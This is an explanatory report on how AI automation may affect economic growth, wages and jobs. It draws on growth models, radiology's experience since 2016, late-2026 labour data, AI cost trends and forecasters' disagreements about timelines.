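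Computing power is still too scarce for this world to be close at hand. Restrepo cites estimates that a human brain performs the equivalent of 10<sup>16</sup> to 10<sup>18</sup> operations a second. The world's AI chips, equivalent to about 15 million H100s in January 2026, could perform about 1.5 × 10<sup>22</sup> operations a second, which matches 15,000 to 1.5 million brains. If that capacity kept growing 2.5-fold a year, it would match eight billion brains in roughly 9 to 14 years. The comparison is crude, because models already do some work with far less computing than a brain uses and still can't do other work with any amount of computing.

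### The reward for automating a bottleneck

The Baumol effect makes unautomated tasks expensive, which gives companies a reason to automate them. In the ten-hour job, automating the first half hour raises output by about 5%. When only one hour is left, automating half of it doubles output. Automating a half hour is then about twenty times as valuable, so a company would pay far more to develop the necessary AI.

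Employers have a further incentive to automate a task when it is the only one keeping a worker in a job. Imas gives the example of a task that costs $10 million to automate. If 19 other human tasks remain, the company still needs the worker, but if this task is the last, automating it saves the whole wage. Automation of a job may therefore be slow for years and then finish abruptly. Imas is particularly worried about long-distance truck drivers, whose work is mostly driving.

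Coey (2026), in *Why Economists and AI optimists talk past each other*, makes a related criticism of Jones and Tonetti. Their model has a single stock of ideas that improves machines at all tasks, but companies would direct research at the bottlenecks, where it pays most. Coey also suggests treating AI agents as digital workers whose number can grow with investment, which would directly relieve the shortage of human labour. Both changes would probably make growth accelerate sooner, though Coey did not model by how much.

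*Data-Driven Automation* (2026) models one way automation could outweigh the Baumol effect. When tasks are hard to substitute for one another, capital flows disproportionately to those for which AI has little data. Automation keeps spreading and eventually leaves production entirely to capital.

But a high reward does not always produce the technology. Nursing, teaching and childcare have been getting more expensive relative to manufactured goods for decades, as Baumol's theory predicts, and they still need people. Until recently no machine could hold a conversation, let alone look after a child, so companies had little technology to build on. AI has changed that for some of these tasks but not others. The high reward will probably keep companies trying, which makes a permanent stall less likely, but it can't overcome a legal ban or supply training data that do not exist.

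### Slow growth, stalled automation and high wages

In the models, slow growth, stalled automation and high wages for the remaining human tasks can occur separately, though people often treat them as one outcome.

| Case | Automation | Output growth | Pay for human work |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5% of tasks always need people (Jones and Tonetti) | Stops at 95% | Falls to the rate at which people improve | Nearly all income |
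| Machines take over a constant share of the remaining tasks each year (Aghion and colleagues) | Continues without end | Steady | About two thirds of income |
| A burst of automation, then a long tail (Korinek and Suh) | Slows sharply, then continues | Continues | Collapses, then recovers |
| AI does all bottleneck work (Restrepo) | May never reach supplementary work | Follows computing power | Limited by the cost of computing |

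Growth can be slow while automation speeds up. In the slower simulation by Jones and Tonetti, machines take over tasks at an increasing rate, yet by 2060 income per person is only 13% higher than it would have been with constant growth. Automation can also stop without slowing growth, if the remaining tasks are supplementary.

High wages are weak evidence of a stall in automation, because they can be temporary. Restrepo expects workers whose skills AI cannot yet replace to earn a premium until AI takes over the last task that needs those skills. Electricians may be earning such a premium now, since Lichtenberg reports that construction workers on data centres earn about 32% more than those on other projects. Part of that premium comes from the building boom and would end with it, even if electrical work were never automated.

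Data for the whole economy may not reveal for a long time whether some tasks will always need people. In the slower simulation, Jones and Tonetti compare a future in which 3% of tasks always need people with one in which machines eventually do everything. Growth eventually falls to a low rate in the first and explodes in the second, but the two paths are indistinguishable for the next 75 years.

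## Work that stays with people after machines can do it

In most of the models above, machines take over a task as soon as they can do it cheaply enough. In practice, employers often keep people on such work longer. The law may require a person, customers may want one, and changing how a firm works costs money. It can also be cheaper to leave the last part of a task to a person than to automate it. Radiology, the medical specialty of interpreting X-rays and other scans, is the best-known case.

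### Radiology since 2016

In 2016 Geoffrey Hinton told a conference in Toronto that people should stop training radiologists, because AI would outperform them within five years, or ten at most. *A decade after the 'Godfather of AI' said radiologists were obsolete* (Quiroz-Gutierrez, 2026) reports that Hinton said in 2025 he had meant only image analysis.

He was partly right about reading images. The review *Autonomous chest x-ray image classification, capabilities and prospects* reports that AI systems catch 97.8% of abnormal X-rays on average, while radiologists catch between 53.6% and 95.5%, depending on their experience and the disease. The comparison somewhat overstates the software's advantage, because its makers can make it catch more abnormal X-rays by accepting more false alarms. On average, the systems could handle about 42% of X-rays without a human reader.

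Newer systems draft the whole report. The company Aidoc tested one on more than 20,000 CT scans and chest X-rays, and specialists judged the final reports without knowing which radiologists had used it. *New Study Examines Radiologist Interpretation Quality With First Read AI* (Imaging Technology News, 2026) reports that they found discrepancies in 2.4% of CT reports written with the AI and 4.4% of those written without it. For chest X-rays, the rates were 3.3% and 4.8%. These results are preliminary and come from the vendor. *Aidoc wins breakthrough nod for AI that reads chest X-rays* (Reuter, 2026) reports that the FDA, the American regulator, has given a "breakthrough" designation to Aidoc's chest X-ray software, which covers more than 100 findings. The designation speeds up the review but is not an approval.

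General-purpose models still make mistakes that would be dangerous if nobody checked their work. Sharma, Sharma and Baalwan (2026), in *ClinEdge*, tested seven of them on 32 real cases, each with a feature known to mislead AI, and found that the models stopped reading an image at the first abnormality. The cases are too unusual to show how often the models would err in ordinary practice.

Meanwhile the profession has grown. The American College of Radiology reports that the United States had 17.3% more radiologists in 2023 than in 2014, and HealthManagement (2025) puts the number at roughly 37,500. Radiology Business' *Radiologists earning an average of $571,000, up 9% year over year* gives average pay for 2025, based on responses from only about 177 radiologists. Another survey, in AuntMinnie's *Interventional radiology tops compensation growth in 2025*, found a rise of 6.6%. Some of the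 increase in pay reflects a shortage, since the share of radiologists who leave the profession each year more than doubled between 2014 and 2022.

Radiologists still have work partly because they do more than read images. In *AI isn't replacing radiologists*, Mousa cites a 2012 study of three hospitals in which reading took only 36% of their time. They spent the rest supervising scans, advising other doctors and teaching. Demand also rises when scans get faster. After hospitals replaced film with digital images, radiologists at Vancouver General completed 98% more CT work within a year. Nobody lost a job, and insured patients in the United States had 60% more scans on average in 2008 than in 2000.

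These two facts allow a rough estimate of how much automation the profession could absorb. If AI did all the reading and radiologists did everything else, the same staff could handle 1.56 times as many scans (1/(1 − 0.36)). Their caseload grew by 25% between 2018 and early 2025, and at that pace demand would catch up in about 14 years. If AI took over the reading gradually, there might be no job losses, but a sudden change would leave a third of radiologists without enough work. The American College of Radiology cites much slower projections, in which even CT scans increase by only 25% by 2055, so demand would take decades to catch up. The 36% figure is also out of date for some radiologists. A reader of Mousa's article objected that many now work from home and do almost nothing but read images.

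### Licences, payment and liability

A hospital that let AI read scans alone would save radiologists' time but could lose payment for the scans and its malpractice coverage. Medicare and Medicaid, the American public insurers, pay only if a licensed physician makes the final reading. The FDA requires much stronger evidence for software that works without a physician. Many malpractice insurers cover only diagnoses that a physician has reviewed, because one software fault could harm thousands of patients before anyone noticed.

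These barriers have started to weaken in narrow areas. In 2018 the FDA authorised IDx-DR, software that checks photographs of the eye for damage from diabetes without needing a doctor to interpret them. Its maker solved the insurance problem by agreeing to compensate clinics for the software's errors if the clinics follow the instructions. In September 2026 the Berlin company Vara obtained European certification for AI that reports clearly normal mammograms "in place of a radiologist rather than alongside one". European screening programmes have every mammogram read twice, and about 97% turn out normal, so the AI could save radiologists a lot of work.

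The evidence for letting AI clear mammograms alone is weaker than the CE mark suggests. The Next Web's *Vara wins world’s first CE mark for AI that clears mammograms alone* points out that the company's main study, of 463,094 women, tested AI as an aid to radiologists. Radiologists found 6.7 cancers per 1,000 women with it and 5.7 without, but they chose when to use it. Whether anyone uses the autonomous version will depend on national guidelines.

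Some managers want to automate faster. Mitchell Katz, who runs New York City's public hospitals, says they could already replace "a great deal of radiologists". AuntMinnie's *Replacing radiologists doesn’t remove risk -- it moves it to patients* reports his claim and disagrees with it.

Liability will probably become a weaker reason to keep people in these jobs as AI improves, because insurers can price a risk once they have enough data, and the makers of reliable systems can offer to carry it. Licensing could keep work with people for much longer. Cheaper AI gives hospitals a stronger reason to lobby for change, but a rule that requires a doctor stays in force until someone repeals it, and doctors have a say in that. Regulators also have reason for caution. From 2001 Medicare paid radiologists $7 extra per mammogram for using an early form of computer-aided detection, and by 2010 radiologists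 were using it on about 74% of mammograms. In a study of 43 clinics, those that adopted it did 20% more biopsies but found no more cancer. Medicare ended the extra payment in 2018.

### Customers who want a person

Tonie Reincke, a Texas radiologist, told Quiroz-Gutierrez that a computer can't hold a crying patient's hand. But many patients never meet the person who reads their scan, so the need for human comfort protects only part of the profession.

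People who prefer human workers because they distrust machines tend to lose that preference with experience. Passengers once wanted an attendant in the lift, and hardly anyone misses one now. The preference lasts longer when the person is part of what the customer is buying. People still follow human chess tournaments, even though a computer beat the world champion in 1997 and a phone now plays better than any of the competitors.

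Even then, price matters. A parent might pay twice as much for a human tutor as for an equally good AI, but few would pay fifty times as much. As AI gets cheaper, human service could become a luxury in fields where it is now normal. But people who spend less on everything else will have more money left for it.

### Reorganisation and partial automation

A hospital that is allowed to use AI still has to make it work with its own scanners and records. Mousa reports that a system's accuracy can drop by as much as 20 percentage points outside the hospital that supplied its training data. Most systems also answer only one question about one type of scan, so a radiologist would need dozens of them. A 2024 investigation estimated that only 48% of radiologists used AI.

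Other industries have had similar trouble. Krass's *How Much Will AI Impact Tomorrow's Workforce?* cites a 2026 working paper in which eight in ten senior executives said AI had made no difference to their organisation's employment or productivity. This barrier should erode, because firms pay most of the cost only once. One general system can replace many narrow ones, agents can write the software that connects it to a firm's records, and new firms can organise around AI from the start. How long this takes depends partly on how quickly such firms take business from older ones.

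Partial automation can remain the cheapest choice even after a firm has finished reorganising. Li and colleagues asked 3,778 workers and other experts how accurate AI would have to be at each visual task, then estimated how much human time each level of accuracy would save. Most of the worthwhile savings came from automating part of a task. They conclude that partial automation is often the best arrangement in the long run, not just a stage on the way to full automation.

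The conclusion is less reassuring for workers than it sounds. In the made-up example below, a firm pays people $100,000 a year to do a task, and the cost of the AI triples each time the work left to them is halved. The last three columns show the firm's total yearly cost, including wages.

| Share of the work AI does | Cost of the AI | One firm pays for it | Ten firms share it | A hundred firms share it |
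|---|---|---|---|---|
| 80% | $4,000 | $24,000 | $20,400 | $20,040 |
| 90% | $12,000 | **$22,000** | $11,200 | $10,120 |
| 95% | $36,000 | $41,000 | **$8,600** | $5,360 |
| 97.5% | $108,000 | $110,500 | $13,300 | **$3,580** |
| 98.75% | $324,000 | $325,250 | $33,650 | $4,490 |

The cheapest option in each column, in bold, always leaves some work for people, but their share falls from 10% to 5% and then to 2.5%. A tenfold fall in the cost of AI would have the same effect as ten firms sharing it. Li and colleagues likewise find that when one supplier serves the whole economy, the firms that adopt AI usually automate most of the task. Partial automation may therefore last indefinitely but protect fewer and fewer jobs, unless demand for the work grows as fast as the human share shrinks.

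The arrangement also depends on people doing their part well. In a 2004 experiment that Mousa describes, specialists who read mammograms with computer prompts found barely half of the cancers, while others who read the same films without prompts found 68%. Many of those with prompts seem to have assumed that a film without a prompt showed no cancer. If checkers rely on the AI in this way, an employer gets little benefit from paying them.

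### Which tasks disappear

Automation can raise or lower the pay of the workers who remain, depending on which of their tasks it removes. In *Beyond Job Displacement*, Autor and Thompson compare two office jobs over about four decades. Computers took over much of the routine work in both.

| | Accounting clerks | Inventory clerks |
|---|---|---|
| Work that computers took over | Filing and basic arithmetic | Tracking stock and calculating prices |
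| Work that remained | Difficult reconciliations and problem-solving | Counting and stocking |
| Change in pay | +39% | −13% |
| Change in number of jobs | −32% | +175% |

Accounting clerks lost their simplest tasks to automation. The remaining work needed more expertise, so fewer people qualified and those who did earned more. Inventory clerks lost their most skilled tasks, which opened the job to many more people and pushed pay down. Krass adds the example of satellite navigation, which let people drive passengers for a living without knowing the streets.

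Two occupations prove little, and the growth of online retail must have created many of the inventory jobs. Autor and Thompson also analysed 303 American occupations from 1980 to 2018. They measured the expertise a task requires by the words in its description, assuming that expert tasks need rarer and more specialised words. When an occupation's required expertise rose by one standard deviation (a measure of the typical spread between occupations), its pay rose by 18%, and employment tended to fall. Losing tasks separately lowered both pay and employment because there was less work to do.

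Pay and employment have both risen in radiology. A change in expertise alone would have moved them in opposite directions, so growing demand is probably the main cause. The framework is more useful for predicting what happens next. If AI clears the normal scans, radiologists will be left with the difficult ones, and their expertise should become more valuable. If AI becomes better than they are at the difficult ones too, the remaining work might be explaining results and supervising scans, which people with less training could do. Pay would then fall unless the law still reserved the work for doctors.

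### Jobs data in late 2026

American unemployment was 4.0% in November 2026, but hiring had stalled and the number of jobs fell by 6,000, according to HRD America's *November jobs report shows surprise loss of 6,000 U.S. jobs*. Fortune's *Goldman crunches the layoff math* reports that Goldman Sachs counted 208,000 layoffs that companies attributed to AI between May 2023 and October 2026. That is about 5,000 a month, compared with the around 1.7 million people American employers normally lay off or dismiss each month. Goldman also estimates that there are 319,000 more construction jobs connected with data centres than the earlier trend would predict.

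Company statements are a poor guide to AI's effect on jobs. Some firms may blame AI for cuts they would have made anyway. Others cut staff to pay for AI rather than to replace workers with it. *Rethinking Automation Risk* (Broady, Dunson and Barr, 2026) mentions Oracle, which began layoffs in March that could affect 20,000 to 30,000 people while it spent more on data centres. Layoff counts also leave out firms that only stop hiring.

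Studies of young workers look for that. *Canaries in the Coal Mine?* (Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen, 2025) used payroll records covering millions of Americans and found that employment of people aged 22 to 25 in the occupations most exposed to AI had fallen by 13% relative to less exposed ones since late 2022, while older workers in the same occupations kept their jobs. *Generative AI as Seniority-Biased Technological Change* (Hosseini and Lichtinger, 2025) studied 285,000 American firms and found that junior employment fell at firms that adopted AI relative to those that did not, mostly because the adopters hired fewer people. Anthropic's finding of slower hiring among the young, described earlier, is consistent with both results.

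But interest rates also rose in 2022, and technology companies stopped hiring after expanding too fast during the pandemic. Brynjolfsson and colleagues compared workers within the same firm. This accounts for firms that cut back equally on all workers, but not for firms that cut back mainly on junior programmers. *Large Language Models, Small Labor Market Effects* (Humlum and Vestergaard, 2025) linked surveys of 25,000 workers in Denmark to official records and ruled out average effects on pay or hours above 1%. Broady and colleagues found that the American occupations in which AI is most applicable gained jobs and pay between 2019 and 2024. All these data predate the AI agents of 2026.

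These figures cannot show whether automation has stalled or is only beginning, because both would look much the same today. The layoffs in Goldman's count amount to about 0.12% of the American labour force, and even if the total doubled every year, it would take three years to reach about 1%. The unemployment rate adds little, because it leaves out people who move to worse jobs or stop looking for work. Rising pay does not prove that a job is safe either. Radiologists' pay would probably look just as healthy if Medicare were a year away from agreeing to pay for scans read only by AI.

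Trends in jobs and output over the next few years will be more informative than current levels. If automation is stalling, the decline in junior jobs would level off even as models improved. If it is still at an early stage, the decline should spread to experienced workers, and output per worker should rise in the occupations that use AI most.

### How long adoption takes

Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, computer scientists at Princeton, argue in *AI as Normal Technology* (2025) that AI will take decades to transform the economy, however quickly the models improve. They distinguish between inventing a method, building products that use it, and getting people to adopt those products. Adoption is limited by how fast people and institutions change their habits, and it is slowest where mistakes are dangerous. Their main precedent is electricity. Factories that merely replaced a steam engine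 with an electric motor gained little. The large gains came about forty years later, after owners redesigned their buildings and retrained their workers so that each machine could have its own motor.

Narayanan and Kapoor anticipated the objection that AI already has many users by distinguishing how many people use it from how much they use it. According to Broady and colleagues, about 10% of the world's population had adopted ChatGPT by July 2025, less than three years after its launch. OpenAI's *DevDay 2026 Recap* reports 1.2 billion weekly users across its products in September 2026. Narayanan and Kapoor's evidence is from August 2024, when 40% of American adults used generative AI, but most used it so rarely that it accounted for only 0.5 to 3.5% of working hours.

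AI companies' revenue suggests that businesses are using the technology, because they do not keep paying for something they rarely use. The combined annualised revenue of OpenAI and Anthropic more than tripled in the first eight months of 2026. It is still less than 1% of what American employers spend on pay, but electricity spread much more slowly. A customer can start using AI with an internet connection, without first rebuilding a factory.

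Programming has changed fastest. Broady and colleagues report that Spotify says most of its developers now review AI-written code instead of writing their own. Programmers need no licence, can test the results at once, and already work entirely on computers. An estimate of decades now looks far too long for occupations like theirs, but it is more reasonable for medicine. Ten years after Hinton's prediction, Vara received the first certificate for AI to clear mammograms on its own, and no screening programme has to use it.

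## What would still be automated if AI stopped improving

If nobody ever trained a model better than the best ones of December 2026, automation would still continue, because people do not yet use AI for everything it can do. Anthropic's March study found that even in computing occupations, people used Claude for far fewer tasks than it could help with. Gusev and Bernal Neira got some of their research results from GPT-5.6 Sol, which had been publicly available for almost two months. They think most theoretical research in fields like theirs could already work this way, though little of it does. Developers could also make AI cheaper, build better software around it and use more computation on each task.

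### How quickly a fixed capability gets cheaper

Roodman and Bye (2026), in *AI is getting cheaper faster than any other transformative technology*, found that the lowest cost of reaching a given score on five tests of mathematics, science and games of skill fell 13-fold a year. In early 2025, OpenAI's o3 could score 75% on the science questions in GPQA Diamond for about 30 cents a question. Within 18 months, GPT-5.6 Luna did equally well for 0.04 cents a question.

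Prices fall fastest when a capability is new, by a factor of 75 a year, but two years later they fall by a factor of only 4.7 a year. Roodman and Bye suggest this is because companies can briefly charge a premium for a new capability before competitors catch up. If the decline slowed evenly between those two rates, today's best performance would cost about 37 times less after one year and 350 times less after two.

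The fall would probably be smaller if the best models stopped improving. Small models have improved partly by training on the output of ever better large ones, and those gains would run out. As a reader of the article pointed out, investors also cover some of the developers' losses, and they might stop. But developers could use many of their research chips to serve customers. Training and experiments have used about two thirds of AI's electricity, so giving them up entirely would triple the capacity for customers.

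Typical buyers have seen a slower decline. *The Economic Depreciation of Artificial Intelligence Capital* (2026) finds that token prices fell 71% a year after adjustment for capability, speed and other features. Almost none of this came from price cuts on models already on sale. Weighted by use, their prices rose about 11% a year, because two popular models became more expensive after a promotional launch. To keep prices falling quickly, developers would therefore have to keep training new models that are equally good but cheaper. If all training stopped, further price declines would depend mainly on better chips and more efficient software for running the old models.

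| What gets cheaper | Yearly fall | Time for a tenfold fall |
|---|---|---|
| Cheapest way to reach a test score | 13-fold | 11 months |
| The same, two years after a model first reached it | 4.7-fold | 18 months |
| Tokens, adjusted for capability | 3.4-fold | 22 months |
| Computing power, from better chips alone | 1.49-fold | 5.8 years |

Zhu (2026), in *The Price of Intelligence*, found no clear decline in the price per completed task, because reasoning models used more tokens as each token got cheaper. A fixed model would need about the same number of tokens for a task every year, so the price per task would fall about as fast as the price per token unless buyers spent the savings on longer reasoning.

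OpenAI's proof about fluid flow cost roughly a million dollars in computing, by an outside estimate. After a hundredfold fall in price, a university department could pay for a search of that size. Epoch AI's upper estimate is that the world could soon run nearly 2 billion agents, about one for every four people, if they use cheap models. Someone would have to decide which of the agents' results to trust.

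### When checking costs more than the AI

Checking AI's output already takes up much of the time that AI saves. Gusev and Bernal Neira cite a survey of 637 American and British scientists in which 46% of those whose work AI sped up spent over a quarter of the time saved on checking.

A made-up task shows how checking limits the benefit of cheaper AI. A person can do the task in two hours for $120. An AI attempt costs $6, and a worker paid $60 an hour then checks the result. If the attempt fails, the AI tries again. When a is the price of an attempt, c is the cost of a check, and p is the chance of success, the average cost of a good result is:

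(a + c)/p

AI is cheaper than the person if (a + c)/p is below $120, so p must be above (a + c)/120. The break-even point is the same if the firm hands the task to a person after the first failure. The table shows what happens when the price of an attempt falls from $6 to 60 cents.

| Checking time per attempt | Break-even success rate at $6 | At $0.60 | Cost per good result at $6, if half of attempts succeed | At $0.60 |
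|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (a program checks) | 5% | 0.5% | $12 | $1.20 |
| 10 minutes | 13% | 9% | $32 | $21 |
| 40 minutes | 38% | 34% | $92 | $81 |
| 90 minutes | 80% | 76% | $192 | $181 |

When a program can check the work, a tenfold cut in the price of AI lowers the success rate at which AI is worth using to a tenth of what it was. When a person has to spend 40 minutes checking, the same price cut lowers this break-even rate by only four percentage points. Even free AI would have to succeed a third of the time, because checking takes a third as long as doing the task. Cutting the check to 20 minutes would help much more, lowering the break-even rate to 22% with no change in the price of AI.

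Cheap AI could still help by filtering out bad results before a person sees them. Suppose an AI reviewer costs as much as an attempt, passes every good result and rejects 80% of the bad ones. In the 40-minute case, a good result costs $72 at the old price and $50 at the new one. Such a reviewer may be hard to build, though, since the Center for AI Safety's automated grading of GPT-5.5's freelance projects was far too lenient.

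### Work that would stay out of reach

Extra attempts don't help on a task that a model always gets wrong. If models cannot tell which untested research idea is best, running a thousand of them will not produce a reliable answer. Companies could give a fixed model better notes about their customers, but it would still not learn a job over a year as an employee does. The podcaster Dwarkesh Patel, who expects very rapid progress, says in *Responding to objections to recursive self-improvement* (2026) that current models are less productive because they lack certain learning abilities. He calls it totally wrong to think that a system like GPT-6 could automate all white-collar work.

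Robots would spread to more factories and homes, but only for tasks that their current models can handle. Reliability would improve only where firms could add checks or simplify the work. As wages rose for the remaining human tasks, companies would have more reason to automate them, but they would have to use conventional machines or redesign the work.

Existing AI would still change office work a lot, though probably slowly. Firms would know exactly what AI could do, and their software would not go out of date every few months. Some might reorganise sooner because there would be no point in waiting for a better model.

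### The OECD's four scenarios

The OECD's *Exploring possible AI trajectories through 2030* (2026) also considers a world in which progress stops, but about a year earlier. Bengio and colleagues describe its four scenarios as follows.

| Progress after 2025 | AI in 2030 | What would lead there |
|---|---|---|
| Stalls | Quickly does some tasks that take people hours, but makes errors and needs detailed prompts and human review | Diminishing returns, too little compute, falling investment or no new breakthroughs |
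| Slows | A useful assistant that can use a computer, remember relevant facts and correct its mistakes, but not robustly learn new skills | Reasoning carries over poorly to new areas, and investors see lower returns |
| Continues | An expert collaborator that finishes many month-long computer tasks from general directions and learns on the job to some extent | Compute and data keep growing, and new methods overcome current weaknesses |
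| Accelerates | Matches or surpasses people at cognitive work and learns as it goes, though robots mostly still lag behind people | Major breakthroughs, with AI doing more of the research |

In the OECD's stalled scenario, AI still cannot stay coherent over long, complex tasks in 2030. Progress did not stall in 2026, however, and by September the agents that Gusev and Bernal Neira used could already carry on research for weeks. A plateau that began now would therefore leave the world with considerably better AI than in that scenario.

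In other respects the scenario still fits. Models make errors that people have to catch, cannot reliably learn new skills while in use, and do poorly in changing physical surroundings. But no single scenario describes the AI of late 2026 well. In mathematics, AI has gone beyond the month-long tasks of the third scenario, while the best agent in July completed fewer than one in six freelance projects acceptably, which is closer to the first. The OECD paper warned of such a split if gains from reasoning did not generalise, saying AI could remain limited to areas where answers are easy to verify, such as mathematics and structured coding.

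### What divides the forecasters

Forecasts of full automation differ by decades, partly because they refer to different events. Patel changed his forecast in *The avalanche that hit math is coming for AI development* (13 November 2026). Two weeks later he hosted Google DeepMind researcher Ege Erdil and Daniel Kokotajlo of the AI Futures Project in *AI researchers debate what we should do next* (2026). Kokotajlo had just updated his group's forecast dates with Lifland and colleagues. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (Sarma, Bhatt and colleagues, 2026) takes a longer view, reporting a 2023 survey of AI researchers.

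| Forecaster | Event | Forecast |
|---|---|---|
| AI Futures Project | A company would rather have only AI researchers than only the best human ones | Likely in 2027 |
| AI Futures Project | AI can automate all white-collar work | 35 to 65% chance before 2028 |
| Patel | AI matches the best human AI researchers | Within a couple of years |
| Patel | AI matches the best human experts in every field | By 2030 |
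| Erdil | AI surpasses every human expert after an intelligence explosion | About 20% chance before 2029 |
| Erdil | Full automation | Median of 2040 |
| Survey of AI researchers | Machines outperform people at every task | Median of 2047 |
| Survey of AI researchers | Full automation of labour | Median of 2116 |

Erdil traces his disagreement with Kokotajlo mainly to one assumption, the software-only singularity. This is the idea that AI doing AI research could greatly accelerate further progress with a fixed supply of chips and roughly fixed data, so that ten years of progress might take six months. Erdil thinks the evidence for this is too weak to make it likely within three years, while Kokotajlo puts the chance above 50%. Erdil still does not expect a plateau. By the end of 2027, he expects AI that can beat any video game on Steam and control robots that fold laundry at roughly human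 speed.

Patel has moved closer to Kokotajlo's view. Earlier in 2026 he would have said superintelligence was at least most of a decade away. He changed his mind largely because of AI's results in mathematics, which he takes as a preview of AI research. Toby Ord objected that AI shows very little sign of asking powerful questions or finding new fields of mathematics. Patel replies that AI research depends less on these abilities, because developers mostly want methods that measurably improve a model and do not need a theory of why they work. This argument holds for improvements that a small experiment can confirm. It is weaker for improvements that appear only in very large training runs, since AI researchers would have to wait for chips to test them.

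The AI Futures Project's forecasts have moved much earlier in a short time. In *Q1 2026 Timelines Update*, published in April, Kokotajlo expected AI to replace a company's software engineers by mid-2028, where he had previously said late 2029. In August he gave a 50% chance that AI would be able to replace the company's researchers, a harder step, before 2029. By November the whole group expected that step in 2027. Lifland and colleagues say that METR's report on Anthropic influenced them most. They infer from it that AI was speeding up progress 1.7-fold. Even their most aggressive model had put the chance of that happening by then below 4%. Their simpler extrapolations put the replacement of researchers between July 2027 and mid-2028. But the report's key evidence is redacted, and since one report changed the forecast this much, another could reverse the change. In *Quickly, There's No Time*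 (2026), Mowshowitz puts the chance of AI being able to replace researchers in 2027 somewhat below 50%.

All these disagreements are about what AI will be able to do. If no better model appeared, the early forecasts would be wrong, and so would Erdil's forecast of 2040, because they all depend on AI that does not exist yet. The AI Futures Project also defines its milestones by what AI can do. AI could become able to automate all white-collar work in 2027 while hospitals still paid radiologists to sign reports.

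If AI stopped improving, people would still disagree about its economic effects. Narayanan and Kapoor would still expect adoption to take decades, while someone impressed by the growth in AI revenue could expect it to take years. Economists would still disagree about how far cheap machine work can make up for scarce human work. Much of the 69-year gap between the survey's two medians probably comes from the wording of the questions rather than from slow adoption. Sarma and colleagues write that full automation of labour also requires economic deployment, but both questions asked what would be feasible, one about tasks and the other about occupations.

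Investment connects the two kinds of disagreement. If Erdil is right that better software is not enough, AI progress will depend on how many chips the economy can supply. The OECD paper notes that slow productivity gains could weaken investment in AI, and fast ones could strengthen it. Slow adoption could then delay better models as well as the use of existing ones. In a software-only singularity, AI capability could advance a long way before adoption affected it.
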